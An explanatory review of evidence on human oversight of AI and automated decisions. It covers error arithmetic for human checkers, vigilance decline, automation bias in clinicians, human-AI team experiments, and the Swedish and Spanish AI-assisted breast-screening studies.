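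Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculated the most that a person can gain from an aid that gives only yes-or-no answers. If the person and the aid each have a sensitivity of 1, their combined sensitivity is at most about 1.3. If the aid's sensitivity is 2 and the person's is 1, the maximum is about 2.06, so the person adds almost nothing. If the person trusts the better aid too little, the pair does worse than the aid alone. We should therefore expect a person and a machine together to outperform either alone mainly when they are about equally good.

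### When both see the same bad data

Meyer and Kuchar assume that the person and the machine have independent information, but this is often not the case. For example, if a laboratory swaps two blood samples, both the software and the doctor who checks it read the wrong patient's result.

Suppose the machine errs 10 per cent of the time and 40 per cent of its errors come from bad data that the person also relies on. The person catches none of those errors and half of the rest, so h falls from 0.5 to 0.3. The combined error rate is then 9.7 per cent, and the check has lost almost all its value. If more than 46 per cent of the machine's errors come from shared bad data, the check raises the error rate above the machine's own.

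Even with good data, the same cases may be hard for both the software and the person checking it. Edakoth and colleagues found that volunteers missed 8.5 per cent of false matches at the lowest security setting and 21 per cent at the strictest, where the software lets through only pairs of people who look very alike. (They write that detection "dropped by more than half", but by these figures it fell from 91.5 to 79 per cent, while misses more than doubled.) The stricter setting still produces far fewer false matches, so the higher miss rate is no reason to loosen it.

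They also compared four programs of similar accuracy and found that the share of errors volunteers missed was nearly twice as high for one program as for another. A buyer who plans to have people check the output should therefore ask which program's mistakes people are most likely to notice, as well as which program makes the fewest. It also helps if reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends. Otherwise automation bias, which laboratory experiments have measured, can lead them to make the same error as the machine.

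### When errors become rare

So far we have assumed that h stays the same however good the machine is, which is probably wrong. In a study for the Royal Air Force, Norman Mackworth asked participants to watch a pointer move round a clock face in equal steps and report occasional double steps. According to the American National Academies, accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half hour, and then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. The decline doesn't always occur. In a 1977 FAA test, 48 men monitored air traffic displays showing 4, 8 or 16 aircraft for two hours, and only those watching 16 became slower to notice signals.

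*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that Mackworth's signals were gone in a moment, whereas a scan stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. Even when images stay visible, people miss more targets if targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a target fell from 50 per cent to 1 per cent. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too.

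If h fell to 0.3 and f stayed the same, the combined error rate for the machine that errs 2 per cent of the time would rise from 3.94 to 4.3 per cent. But a bored reviewer who accepts half of all outputs without looking would halve both h and f, and the combined rate would fall to about 3 per cent. Inattention can therefore reduce the number of errors when the machine is very good, though this reviewer would also be half as likely to stop a fatal error.

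Checking less may also be rational. Lijo, an independent researcher, models a reviewer who weighs time spent checking against time lost to missed errors. In his example, an error takes 5 minutes to find on average and 10 to repair, but wastes 600 minutes if missed. When 10 per cent of outputs are wrong, the best policy is to check each one for about 12 minutes, which catches 92 per cent of the errors. When 2 per cent are wrong, the best time is about 4 minutes, which catches 58 per cent. Below an error rate of about 0.85 per cent, checking isn't worth the time. Above that rate, a more accurate machine saves the reviewer time, but just as many errors get through. Lijo tested parts of the model only on AI reviewers, so we don't know how well it describes people.

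Keeping a human reviewer constantly vigilant may be expensive. If the reviewer earns a bonus for correct results, checking raises their pay only when the machine has erred. If the machine's error rate falls from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the bonus has to be 100 times as large to give the same incentive to check. Yin and colleagues prove that any payment based only on accuracy, however it is designed, has to grow without limit as the error rate approaches zero.

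Their remedy is to plant errors and pay reviewers for finding them. This makes sense in theory, but experiments on rare targets give some reason for caution. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts seven attempts to help people find rare targets. The only one that worked was mixing in bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it also raised false alarms. So planting errors may increase both h and f.

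### When there are too many cases

When a machine works faster, its human reviewer has no more time to check its output. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a hypothetical review agency that receives three times as many applications while its error rate halves. If it used to approve 20 harmful products in 1,000 applications, it now approves 30 in 3,000.

The effect can be worse if the reviewer has less time per case. Suppose a reviewer has 480 minutes a day to check 100 outputs, of which 2 per cent are wrong. With 4.8 minutes for each output, and Lijo's average of 5 minutes to find an error, the reviewer catches about 62 per cent of the errors, and about 0.8 a day reach the public. If a machine with half the error rate then produces 300 outputs a day, the reviewer has 1.6 minutes for each and catches about 27 per cent of the errors. The number of errors rises from 2 to 3 a day, but the number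 that reach the public rises to about 2.2, nearly three times as many as before.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automation itself can make people worse at supervising it. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, had in mind mainly the operators of industrial plants. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers regard the operator as unreliable, so they automate every task they can.
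2. The operator is left with the tasks that the designers couldn't work out how to automate, plus the job of watching the machine.
3. Skills fade without use. An experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while a novice makes it swing above and below the target. An expert who has only been watching may now perform like the novice.
4. The operator also lacks a feel for what the plant is doing. People who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get one, but an emergency doesn't allow for that.
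5. The operator has to take over when something has already gone wrong, and this takes more skill than normal running.

Automation leaves people the hardest cases and removes the practice they need to handle them. They get less practice as the machine improves, so Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training. She also worried that the first supervisors of automated plants were relying on skills they had gained in years of manual work and that their successors would never acquire those skills.

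She exaggerated when she wrote that nobody can keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour. Mackworth measured a decline of only 10 per cent. The rest of her argument doesn't depend on that claim, but it does assume that the operator gets no other practice. A radiologist who reads half her scans without software keeps practising, and so does an operator whose plant raises alarms every day. Clinical studies have since tried to measure how much skill doctors lose.

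Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators. Simulators can't reproduce faults nobody has thought of, so she wanted simulator training to teach general strategies. But she thought the response to a failure that develops within seconds must be automatic. If engineers can't make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the plant.

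### Five seconds at 110 km/h

Handovers in cars raise the same problem on a shorter timescale. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) note that a handover is safe only if the person is sufficiently aware of the situation. A driver who has been looking at a phone has to look up, work out what is happening and choose what to do.

Suppose, again as an illustration, that the driver takes 5 seconds to respond. At 110 km/h a car covers about 30.6 metres a second, so it travels about 150 metres in that time. Hard braking at 8 metres per second squared then takes another 58 metres. If the car detects a stationary lorry 200 metres ahead and hands over control without braking, it will hit the lorry at nearly 50 km/h, whereas if it brakes immediately it will stop with about 140 metres to spare.

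A sensible design would slow the car while asking the driver to take over, but then the car handles the emergency and the driver deals with what follows. By this arithmetic, a person on the loop can prevent harm that builds up over minutes but can't be expected to prevent a crash that is seconds away.

### What the evidence should show

Designers can have a person review only the outputs that the machine flags as doubtful. Suppose the machine that errs 2 per cent of the time flags 100 of its 1,000 outputs, and 15 of its 20 errors are among them. The person reviews those 100, and the other 900 are under bounded autonomy. With h = 0.5 and f = 0.03 again, the person catches 7.5 errors and introduces about 2.5. That leaves about 15 errors, compared with 20 if nobody checks and 39 if the person checks everything.

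This works only if the cases the machine marks as uncertain are the ones it tends to get wrong. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study for the AI vendor Scale AI, tested AI agents on clinical audit questions. Two agents were almost equally accurate, at 72.8 and 72.5 per cent, but to reach the same target of 76 per cent, people had to review 39.2 per cent of the first agent's cases and only 29.6 per cent of the second's.

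The theory makes different predictions for the three main arrangements:

| Arrangement | When theory favours it | What studies should find |
|---|---|---|
| Approval (human in the loop) | The machine errs fairly often or its errors are very harmful, the person has independent information, and there is time to use it | Most overrides are right, or the few that are right prevent serious harm |
| Supervision (human on the loop) | Trouble develops slowly, an alarm makes it obvious, and the person still practises the task | People rescue the system when they have minutes, and fail when they have seconds |
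| Bounded autonomy | There is too little time to decide, or wrong rejections do more harm than the errors people catch, and audits have shown that the machine is reliable on that kind of case | Adding a person makes results no better, or worse, until cases fall outside the limits |

We learn little about human judgement from a failed check if the person lacked the time or information to do it properly. According to Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), supervisors of AI agents need to know what the system can do, see what it is doing, have control over it, and be able to intervene in time. Studies of supervision should report whether these conditions held.

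They should also report whether anyone was really checking. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* treats an operator who never overrides an imperfect machine as someone who isn't reviewing. That inference is unreliable when the machine rarely errs. If it errs once in 1,000 cases, a careful reviewer who sees 300 will probably never encounter an error. The paper also recommends planting a few known faults, which would show whether the reviewer can find them.

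## Laboratory experiments comparing people, machines and both together

Researchers can give the same cases in a laboratory to people alone, to a machine alone and to people using the machine, then compare the three scores. For their 2024 review, Vaccaro and colleagues searched for experiments published from January 2020 to June 2023 that reported all three. The search returned 5,126 papers, and 74 qualified. Those papers described 106 experiments, which gave 370 comparisons because many tested several designs or measured several outcomes.

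The experiments measured different things, so the reviewers used a common scale, Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread (standard deviation) of the scores. If doctors' marks on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 means the two averages differ by 5 points.

On this scale, people working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.64, but fell short of the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). So the AI usually helped people, but on average, leaving the task to whichever did it better alone would have produced better results. In over 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so this is mostly evidence about augmented intelligence.

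The average hides some large differences:

| Experiments | Pair against the better of the two (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Person stronger alone | +0.46 |
| Machine stronger alone | −0.54 |
| Decisions between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating text, images or other content | +0.19 |

The figure for creative tasks comes from only 34 comparisons and isn't clearly different from zero. The loss of 0.27 is more relevant because most high-stakes decisions in medicine, courts and war are choices between fixed options.

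One study that Vaccaro and colleagues describe shows the difference between the second and third rows. It used the same screen layout, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and people deciding with the AI's help 69 per cent. The help raised people's accuracy by 14 points but left it 4 points below that of the AI alone. In identifying birds, the AI alone again scored 73 per cent, but people alone scored 81 per cent and the pair 90 per cent.

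Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. This is plausible, though they didn't test it. There may also be a simpler reason. Because the person makes the final decision, the pair's score tends to stay near the person's, and people who score 18 points below the machine on their own need a large improvement to match it.

### Newer AI and a reply about learning

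In October 2026 Vaccaro and colleagues published results from *AutoAnalysis*, their automated review of experiments with generative AI. It shares almost no studies with the 2024 review, but the results are similar. Pairs of a person and an AI beat people alone by 0.53 and fell short of whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. The 0.35 shortfall comes from 54 experiments and shrinks to 0.20 without the eight most unusual ones. The confidence interval for the 0.35 overlaps with the earlier one, so we can't say that pairs have got worse. There had been some reason to expect an improvement, because Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Confirmation bias* that the studies from 2022 and 2023 in the first review showed no overall loss or gain. The newer experiments do not continue that trend.

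AI agents did nearly all the work for *AutoAnalysis*, which is a reason for some caution. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers themselves and had a second AI model check others. The second model agreed with 90 per cent of the decisions in the first screening and 83 per cent of those made after reading the full papers. But agreement between models is weak evidence of accuracy. In *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models classify studies of people working with AI. Even when all four runs agreed, about a third of their decisions differed from the labels the researchers gave after reading the full texts.

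Berger, Burton and colleagues replied to the 2024 review by re-examining all 74 of its papers in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025). They found that the typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right, so participants had little chance to learn how good the AI was or where it went wrong. Only 10 of the 74 studies included feedback.

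When the AI explained its output, the pairs scored 0.31 below the better of the person or the AI alone if participants got no feedback, and 0.3 above if they did. This makes sense, because an explanation is more useful to someone who has seen which explanations accompany wrong answers. But the positive figure comes from 24 comparisons, and the true effect could easily be zero. No experiment assigned feedback at random, so the studies with feedback may also have differed in other ways.

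People can also learn from feedback which cases the machine gets wrong, or they can learn that it is better than they are and do what it says. Berger and colleagues had case-by-case data for three studies and found that participants moved towards the better-performing AI when they had informative signals. Someone who learns only to defer will approach the machine's score but never exceed it. Many professionals also get poor feedback. For example, a judge who detains a defendant before trial never finds out whether that person would have come back to court.

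### The lymph-node slides

Supporters of augmented intelligence often quote figures from *Deep Learning for Identifying Metastatic Breast Cancer* (Wang, Khosla and colleagues, 2016), in which the AI had an error rate of 7.5 per cent, the pathologist 3.5 per cent and the two together 0.5 per cent. The team won a competition to find breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, using digital images of tissue slides. Their result is real, but the study didn't test a pathologist using AI, and the percentages aren't error rates in the ordinary sense.

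Wang and colleagues measured the area under the ROC curve, or AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen slide with cancer gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen slide without. The AUC was 0.925 for the AI, 0.966 for the pathologist and 0.995 for the two combined. They subtracted the last two figures from 1 and called the results error rates. The same subtraction for the AI gives 7.5 per cent, which means that it would put 7.5 per cent of such pairs in the wrong order, not that it would misdiagnose 7.5 per cent of patients. A program that gives every cancer slide a score of 0.4 and every healthy one 0.1 has a perfect AUC of 1, but a hospital that acts only on scores above 0.5 would miss every cancer.

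The study's one pathologist also never used the AI. The pathologist examined the 130 test slides independently, and Wang and colleagues later merged those judgements with the AI's by a method they don't describe. (If they tried several methods and kept the best, the result would look better than it should.) So the pathologist had no opportunity to follow a wrong suggestion or reject a right one. The study supports the more modest conclusion that a human and a machine reading the same slides separately can make different mistakes, and that it may be worth having both opinions. Wang and colleagues themselves stress that the two sets of errors weren't strongly correlated.

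Software alone has since come to perform about as well as the combination. *A Robust and Effective Approach Towards Accurate Metastasis Detection and pN-stage Classification* (2018) lists later results on the same test slides, including an AUC of 0.994 for a system from Harvard and MIT. In the terms of the popular quotation, that is an "error rate" of 0.6 per cent, against 0.5 for the 2016 combination. Every program listed was also better at locating the tumours than the pathologist, who had no time limit. Anyone using these slides to argue for keeping a pathologist would now have to show that adding one improves on the newer software's results.

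### Doctors with AI advice

The best-known experiments on doctors who used AI are now mostly of historical interest, because newer models have long surpassed the ones involved. They are still useful for what they show about the doctors.

In 2023 Nikhil Agarwal and others gave radiologists an AI's predictions and found that their average performance did not improve. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgement. Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow on an X-ray and puts the odds of disease at 4 to 1, and the AI gives the same odds. If the odds were even before either looked, and the two judgements were independent, the radiologist should multiply them and get 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. But if the AI is reacting to the same shadow, the odds are still about 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. A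 later study by Yu and others found that AI assistance helped some radiologists and made others worse, in ways that were hard to predict.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which Ethan Goh and others tested diagnosis with GPT-4. They randomly assigned 50 physicians to use either the model plus their normal resources or the normal resources alone. Each had an hour for up to six written cases, and graders marked the reasoning as well as the diagnosis. The median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model by itself scored 16 points more than the physicians without it, or about 90 per cent.

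Physicians with access to a model that scored about 90 per cent on its own scored only 76 per cent. They may have asked it the wrong questions or ignored its correct answers. These explanations call for different remedies, and we can't tell from the scores alone which is right. Written cases also favour the model, because someone has already chosen which facts to include, whereas a doctor with a real patient has to find them.

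Later trials have been somewhat more encouraging. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions one in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance as information arrived step by step, and others that suggest larger benefits when doctors are trained to use AI. In its own randomised experiment, an AI made suggestions while the doctor was still questioning the patient in a simulated consultation. This setup is closer to real practice, but the trial also reported a sign of over-reliance.

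### Following wrong advice

Most experiments on automation bias in doctors test whether they follow a machine's wrong advice, because researchers can simply supply such advice. Fewer test whether doctors miss problems that the machine fails to flag.

The clearest example is a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and others, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the radiologists believed they were seeing suggestions from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

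| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the advice was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the advice was wrong, and they departed from correct advice nearly a fifth of the time. If we apply these rates to the 40 mammograms, the very experienced radiologists would be right about 71 per cent of the time and the inexperienced ones about 62 per cent. The fake AI was designed to be right 70 per cent of the time, so the very experienced radiologists barely improved on it and the inexperienced ones did worse.

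These numbers don't apply to a hospital. A real program would probably be wrong much less often, and a wrong category on the scale isn't always a missed cancer. The experiment also compares right advice with wrong advice, so we can't tell from it how the radiologists would have scored without advice.

A simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals did have that baseline. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that wrong AI advice pushed accuracy well below the baseline, while correct advice made a right decision ten times as probable. The second figure must refer to odds, since a 50 per cent chance of being right cannot rise tenfold. Multiplying the odds by ten would raise that chance to about 91 per cent.

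Newer language models haven't removed the problem. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians using a state-of-the-art model showed significant automation bias, even when the model was wrong. Better AI may also make people less careful, as the theory of rare errors predicts. In a 2022 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, summarised in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, recruiters with high-quality AI read applications less carefully and made worse choices than recruiters with deliberately imperfect AI.

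*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, however, reports a trial with real patients that compared the clinical notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessments with those of doctors who didn't. The two sets of notes were indistinguishable. This is mildly reassuring about copying, although a doctor can follow a chatbot's reasoning without copying its words.

Radiologists ignored good advice in one experiment and followed bad advice in another. These findings are compatible, because someone who gives advice too little weight on average may still give in to it when they feel least sure, and those may be the cases where they most need to think for themselves.

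### Aircraft identification

The largest experiment on a military task is Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from either a human analyst or an AI. They also measured each person's knowledge of AI and experience with it.

People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little skill overestimate how much they have. The difficulty of the task, people's confidence in themselves and how competent the researchers said the adviser was also mattered.

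If the pattern holds for soldiers, giving operators a short introduction to AI could make them trust it too much. But Horowitz and Kahn didn't assign knowledge at random, so people who knew more about AI may have differed in other ways. Their participants were also members of the public, with no training in identifying aircraft and no risk of killing anyone. We can't tell from a survey of civilians whether serving officers would be more careful, because a mistake could be fatal, or would defer more, because they are used to trusting their equipment.

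### Answering before seeing the machine's answer

The obvious remedy for automation bias is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, gathered seven data sets in which clinicians worked this way. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then gave a final one. In five of the seven the AI was simulated. The last two columns of this table follow from the counts of right and wrong answers that Campagner and colleagues provide:

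| Task | First answers correct | AI correct | Final answers correct | Right answers dropped when the AI was wrong | Wrong answers kept when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 9% | 84% |
| Heart traces (ECGs) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 14% | 59% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 10% | 19% |
| Bleeding risk, bowel videos | 73% | 83% | 78% | 15% | 63% |
| Inflammation, small-bowel videos | 78% | 81% | 80% | 15% | 66% |
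| Ulcerative colitis videos | 83% | 80% | 84% | 22% | 66% |
| Growths in the large bowel | 77% | 73% | 80% | 36% | 23% |

In three of the seven, the final answers were better than both the clinicians' first answers and the AI's. In all three, the clinicians' first answers had been slightly better than the AI's. Where the AI was better, the final answers always fell between the two. This is the same pattern as in the 2024 review, and this time all the participants were professionals.

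In the four failures, the clinicians did worse than the AI mainly because they listened to it too little. They usually kept a wrong answer when the AI was right, but rarely gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. In the bleeding study, for example, they kept 649 wrong answers and dropped only 75 right ones. These counts come from Campagner and colleagues, who explain the failures differently. They call them a "dominance trap" and suggest that when an AI is much better, people become too reliant on it and stop correcting it.

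This suggests that clinicians who answer before seeing the AI's advice resist bad advice fairly well, certainly better than Dratsch's radiologists did, but also resist good advice. We can't be sure that answering first was the cause, because none of the seven studies had a comparison group that saw the AI's answer straight away.

There are also reasons to doubt the three successes. The biggest gain, on spinal X-rays, comes from a study of 7 orthopaedists and only 12 images. The procedure also gives people a second look at each case, which could improve their answers even without AI. In the ulcerative colitis study, clinicians got 70 more answers right on the final attempt than on the first. A net 37 of those came from cases where the clinician and the AI had both been right or both been wrong at first, so the AI's answer can't explain them. A fair test would need a comparison group that looked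 twice without AI.

Another remedy is to make people consider the opposite answer. Recchia and colleagues recruited 192 online volunteers to answer hard two-choice questions with help from GPT-4, which was right on 75 per cent of them. They told the volunteers that the model was usually but not always right, and made half of them read its arguments for both answers before talking to it. This made that half more accurate when the model was wrong, but not more accurate overall. Both results are possible because the model was usually right. If reading both arguments raised accuracy by 9 points on the quarter of questions the model got wrong, for example, a loss of 3 points on the rest would cancel the gain. The remedy could still be worthwhile if following the model's wrong answers does much more harm than doubting its right ones.

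In their second study, Recchia and colleagues let people check the model's answers by searching online. The participants became more confident in those answers, including the wrong ones. People may search for confirmation rather than for errors, and on a hard question they may not recognise an error when they find it.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a hopeful 2022 study by Samuel Bowman and others, in which people talking to a language model did better than either the model or people alone. On factual questions, the participants did worse when they talked to the model for more than one turn. Recchia and colleagues think much of the benefit came from participants following a simple rule of answering the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise going with the model's answer. That rule works as long as people know some things the model doesn't, and there will be fewer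 such things as models improve.

Explanations have a mixed record as a remedy. The 2024 review found that they made no significant difference, while *AutoAnalysis* finds that people gain more from AI that explains its output. Explanations can help people do better than they would alone and still increase automation bias, because a persuasive explanation will increase trust in both right and wrong advice. The added trust helps when most of the advice is right.

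### What these experiments can't show

Most participants in these experiments spend an hour or less with a system they have never seen before, which is not enough time for trust to build up or skills to fade. The experiments also have to include plenty of machine errors, or there would be nothing to measure. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment saw 12 wrong suggestions in 40 mammograms. A radiologist whose program makes a serious mistake twice a month may be much less alert than these participants, or may have learnt which images it often gets wrong.

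Volunteers differ from professionals too. *AutoAnalysis* reports that crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, gained less from AI than other participants, so experiments on them may understate how much AI would help a doctor. The crowdworkers also had less reason to care about the answers. But professionals can misjudge answers as well, like the clinicians who clung to wrong ones, so using them doesn't solve every problem.

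Researchers also use the word "team" for very different arrangements. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) sorted 53 experimental papers into five types of team, and they doubt that findings from one type apply to another. In one study, a person and an AI used face recognition to decide whom to let into a building. In another, two people and an AI took reconnaissance photographs from an aircraft. The first task resembles checking a single output, while the second also requires the people to coordinate with each other.

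Shi and colleagues similarly complain that the term "human-AI teaming" covers both an endoscopist watching videos with AI support and a simulated intensive-care team working with an AI agent, though only the second provides direct evidence of how clinicians coordinate around an AI. Only 20 of the 86 papers they read in full stated who could see the AI's output. Without knowing that, we can't tell whether a second doctor's opinion was an independent check or a repetition of the AI's output.

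Finally, the models are old by the time the results appear. *AutoAnalysis* includes only peer-reviewed papers, so even a review from October 2026 is largely about AI that its users have since replaced. If the newer models make fewer errors for people to catch, a hospital that buys one can't assume its doctors will improve on it as much as earlier doctors improved on a weaker model.

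## Clinical studies of AI that assists and AI that decides alone

Clinical studies are slow, partly because a missed cancer may take two years to become apparent. But they can measure harm to real patients, which a one-hour test with 40 images can't.

### The Swedish breast-screening trial

Some of the best evidence comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Radiologists are scarce, so researchers ran the MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) trial to test whether AI could pick the scans that need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned 105,934 women to the usual two readers or to reading with AI.

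Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe how the AI arm worked:

1. A program called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10. Only about 7 per cent of scans scored 10.
3. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above the program also marked suspicious spots, but the radiologists had instructions to read the scan first and switch the marks on afterwards.
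4. The radiologists decided whether to call the woman back for tests. For roughly the riskiest 1 per cent of scans, their instructions were to call her back unless the program was obviously wrong.

The trial's main safety measure was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening doesn't find and that come to light before the next screening or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, give the final results on these, which complete the table:

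| | Radiologists with AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The AI arm found 76 more cancers with 44 per cent fewer readings and almost no extra false alarms, an impressive result for augmented intelligence. The evidence on interval cancers is weaker. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without, but the confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial aimed to show that AI was no more than 20 per cent worse, and narrowly did so, but it didn't show that AI was better.

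The rates also imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers and about 11 fewer appeared afterwards, so the AI arm had about 65 more in total, although random assignment should have given both arms about the same number. Chance may explain some of the difference. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, so finding them early may have helped the women. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily. Hernström and colleagues offer some reassurance, since most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones and the mildest type of non-invasive cancer did not increase. But *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that MASAI measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths. The figure of 80.5 per cent doesn't account for overdiagnosis either, because it counts a harmless cancer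 found at screening as a success.

Radiologists who are shown a low risk score may become less careful. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a small laboratory study in which ten British screening readers looked at cancers the AI had missed. They typically spotted 71 per cent of these cancers unaided and 39 per cent with the AI's help. If the Swedish radiologists became less careful in the same way, the harm was too small to produce a clear rise in interval cancers.

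The radiologists also often disagreed with the program. It put 655 scans in its riskiest group, and they called back only 38.9 per cent of those women, despite their instructions. Recalling the whole group automatically would have added about 400 women to the 1,110 they did call back. Hernström and colleagues conclude that radiologists should have the final decision. That seems reasonable for recalls, at least with this program, but we would need to know how many of those 400 women turned out to have cancer to judge the overrides.

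Detection was 20 per cent higher with AI among the trial's first 80,000 women and 29 per cent higher across the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists learned to work with the program, partly by finding out which of the women they had called back had cancer. This fits Berger and colleagues' argument that people need feedback to use AI well. However, the early figure was imprecise and may have been low by chance.

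At least one radiologist read every scan in MASAI, so the trial compares radiologists working with and without AI and does not test autonomy. It also changed both the number of readers and the help they had, so we can't say how much of the gain came from the software's marks on the images. The software failed to analyse 342 women's scans, which were read by two radiologists as usual. A clinic that no longer had second readers would need another plan for these cases.

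### Letting the AI decide when it is confident

A clinic can save more work by having software handle some scans without a radiologist. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a systematic review, describes two main versions. In the first, the software acts as a gatekeeper, clearing the scans with the lowest scores and sending the rest to one or two radiologists. In the second, it also recalls women with very high scores by itself, and radiologists read only the scans in between. The gatekeepers in the review cleared between 20 and 70 per cent of scans.

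Researchers first used old scans to test dividing the work between software and radiologists. Ridley's *Radiologists and AI* describes a 2022 study of nearly 1.2 million mammograms by two hospitals and Vara, a German software company. They tested the software alone and in a divided workflow. They concluded that dividing the work could both improve accuracy and save time, though Vara had an interest in that conclusion.

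Sarah Verboom and others in the Netherlands tried a more careful rule. Their software estimates the probability of cancer and how certain that estimate is, since even a low score can be unreliable. The software decided alone only when certainty was high, and two radiologists decided the remaining cases. According to AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, they tested the rule on 41,469 mammograms taken from 15,522 women between 2003 and 2018. The set included 332 cancers found by screening and 34 interval cancers. Radiology Business' *‘Hybrid’ AI reading strategy cuts radiologists’ mammography workload by nearly 40%* reports that the rule would have cut the radiologists' workload by about 38 per cent with no change in recalls or cancers found.

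A simulation like this is cheap and can't hurt anyone, but it has to reuse the radiologists' old decisions. Radiologists who saw only the uncertain scans might behave differently, perhaps better, since cancers would be more common in those scans. If the software would have recalled a woman whom the radiologists sent home, nobody did the tests that would show which decision was right. In a press release from RSNA, the radiologists' society that published the study, one of the researchers said she could imagine women going home without a radiologist seeing their scans, but added, "We're not there yet."

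A prospective study in Córdoba, Spain, came closer to letting AI decide alone. It used version 1.7 of Transpara, as Sweden's MASAI trial did. *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)*, from the Maimónides Biomedical Research Institute of Córdoba, describes a plan in which two radiologists, helped by the AI, would read only the scans that scored above 7. Nobody would read the lower-scoring scans, which one radiologist still read in MASAI.

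Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, gives the results for 31,301 women:

| | Two radiologists, no AI | AI clears low scores, two radiologists read the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Women called back | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Radiologists' workload | 100% | 36.4% |

That works out at about 31 more cancers detected and 220 more recalls, or roughly seven recalls for each extra cancer, about the same ratio as in ordinary screening there. The gain came from ordinary mammograms. Detection and recalls stayed the same with tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image of the breast.

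The autonomous part of the strategy can't have found any of the extra cancers, because software that clears a scan can only miss a cancer or correctly find nothing. The gain must have come from the third of scans that people read, where they had AI support and a higher proportion of cancers to find. We can tell only that clearing scans lost fewer cancers than assisted reading gained. A hospital could in principle use assisted reading for every scan and find even more cancers, but it would then save no work.

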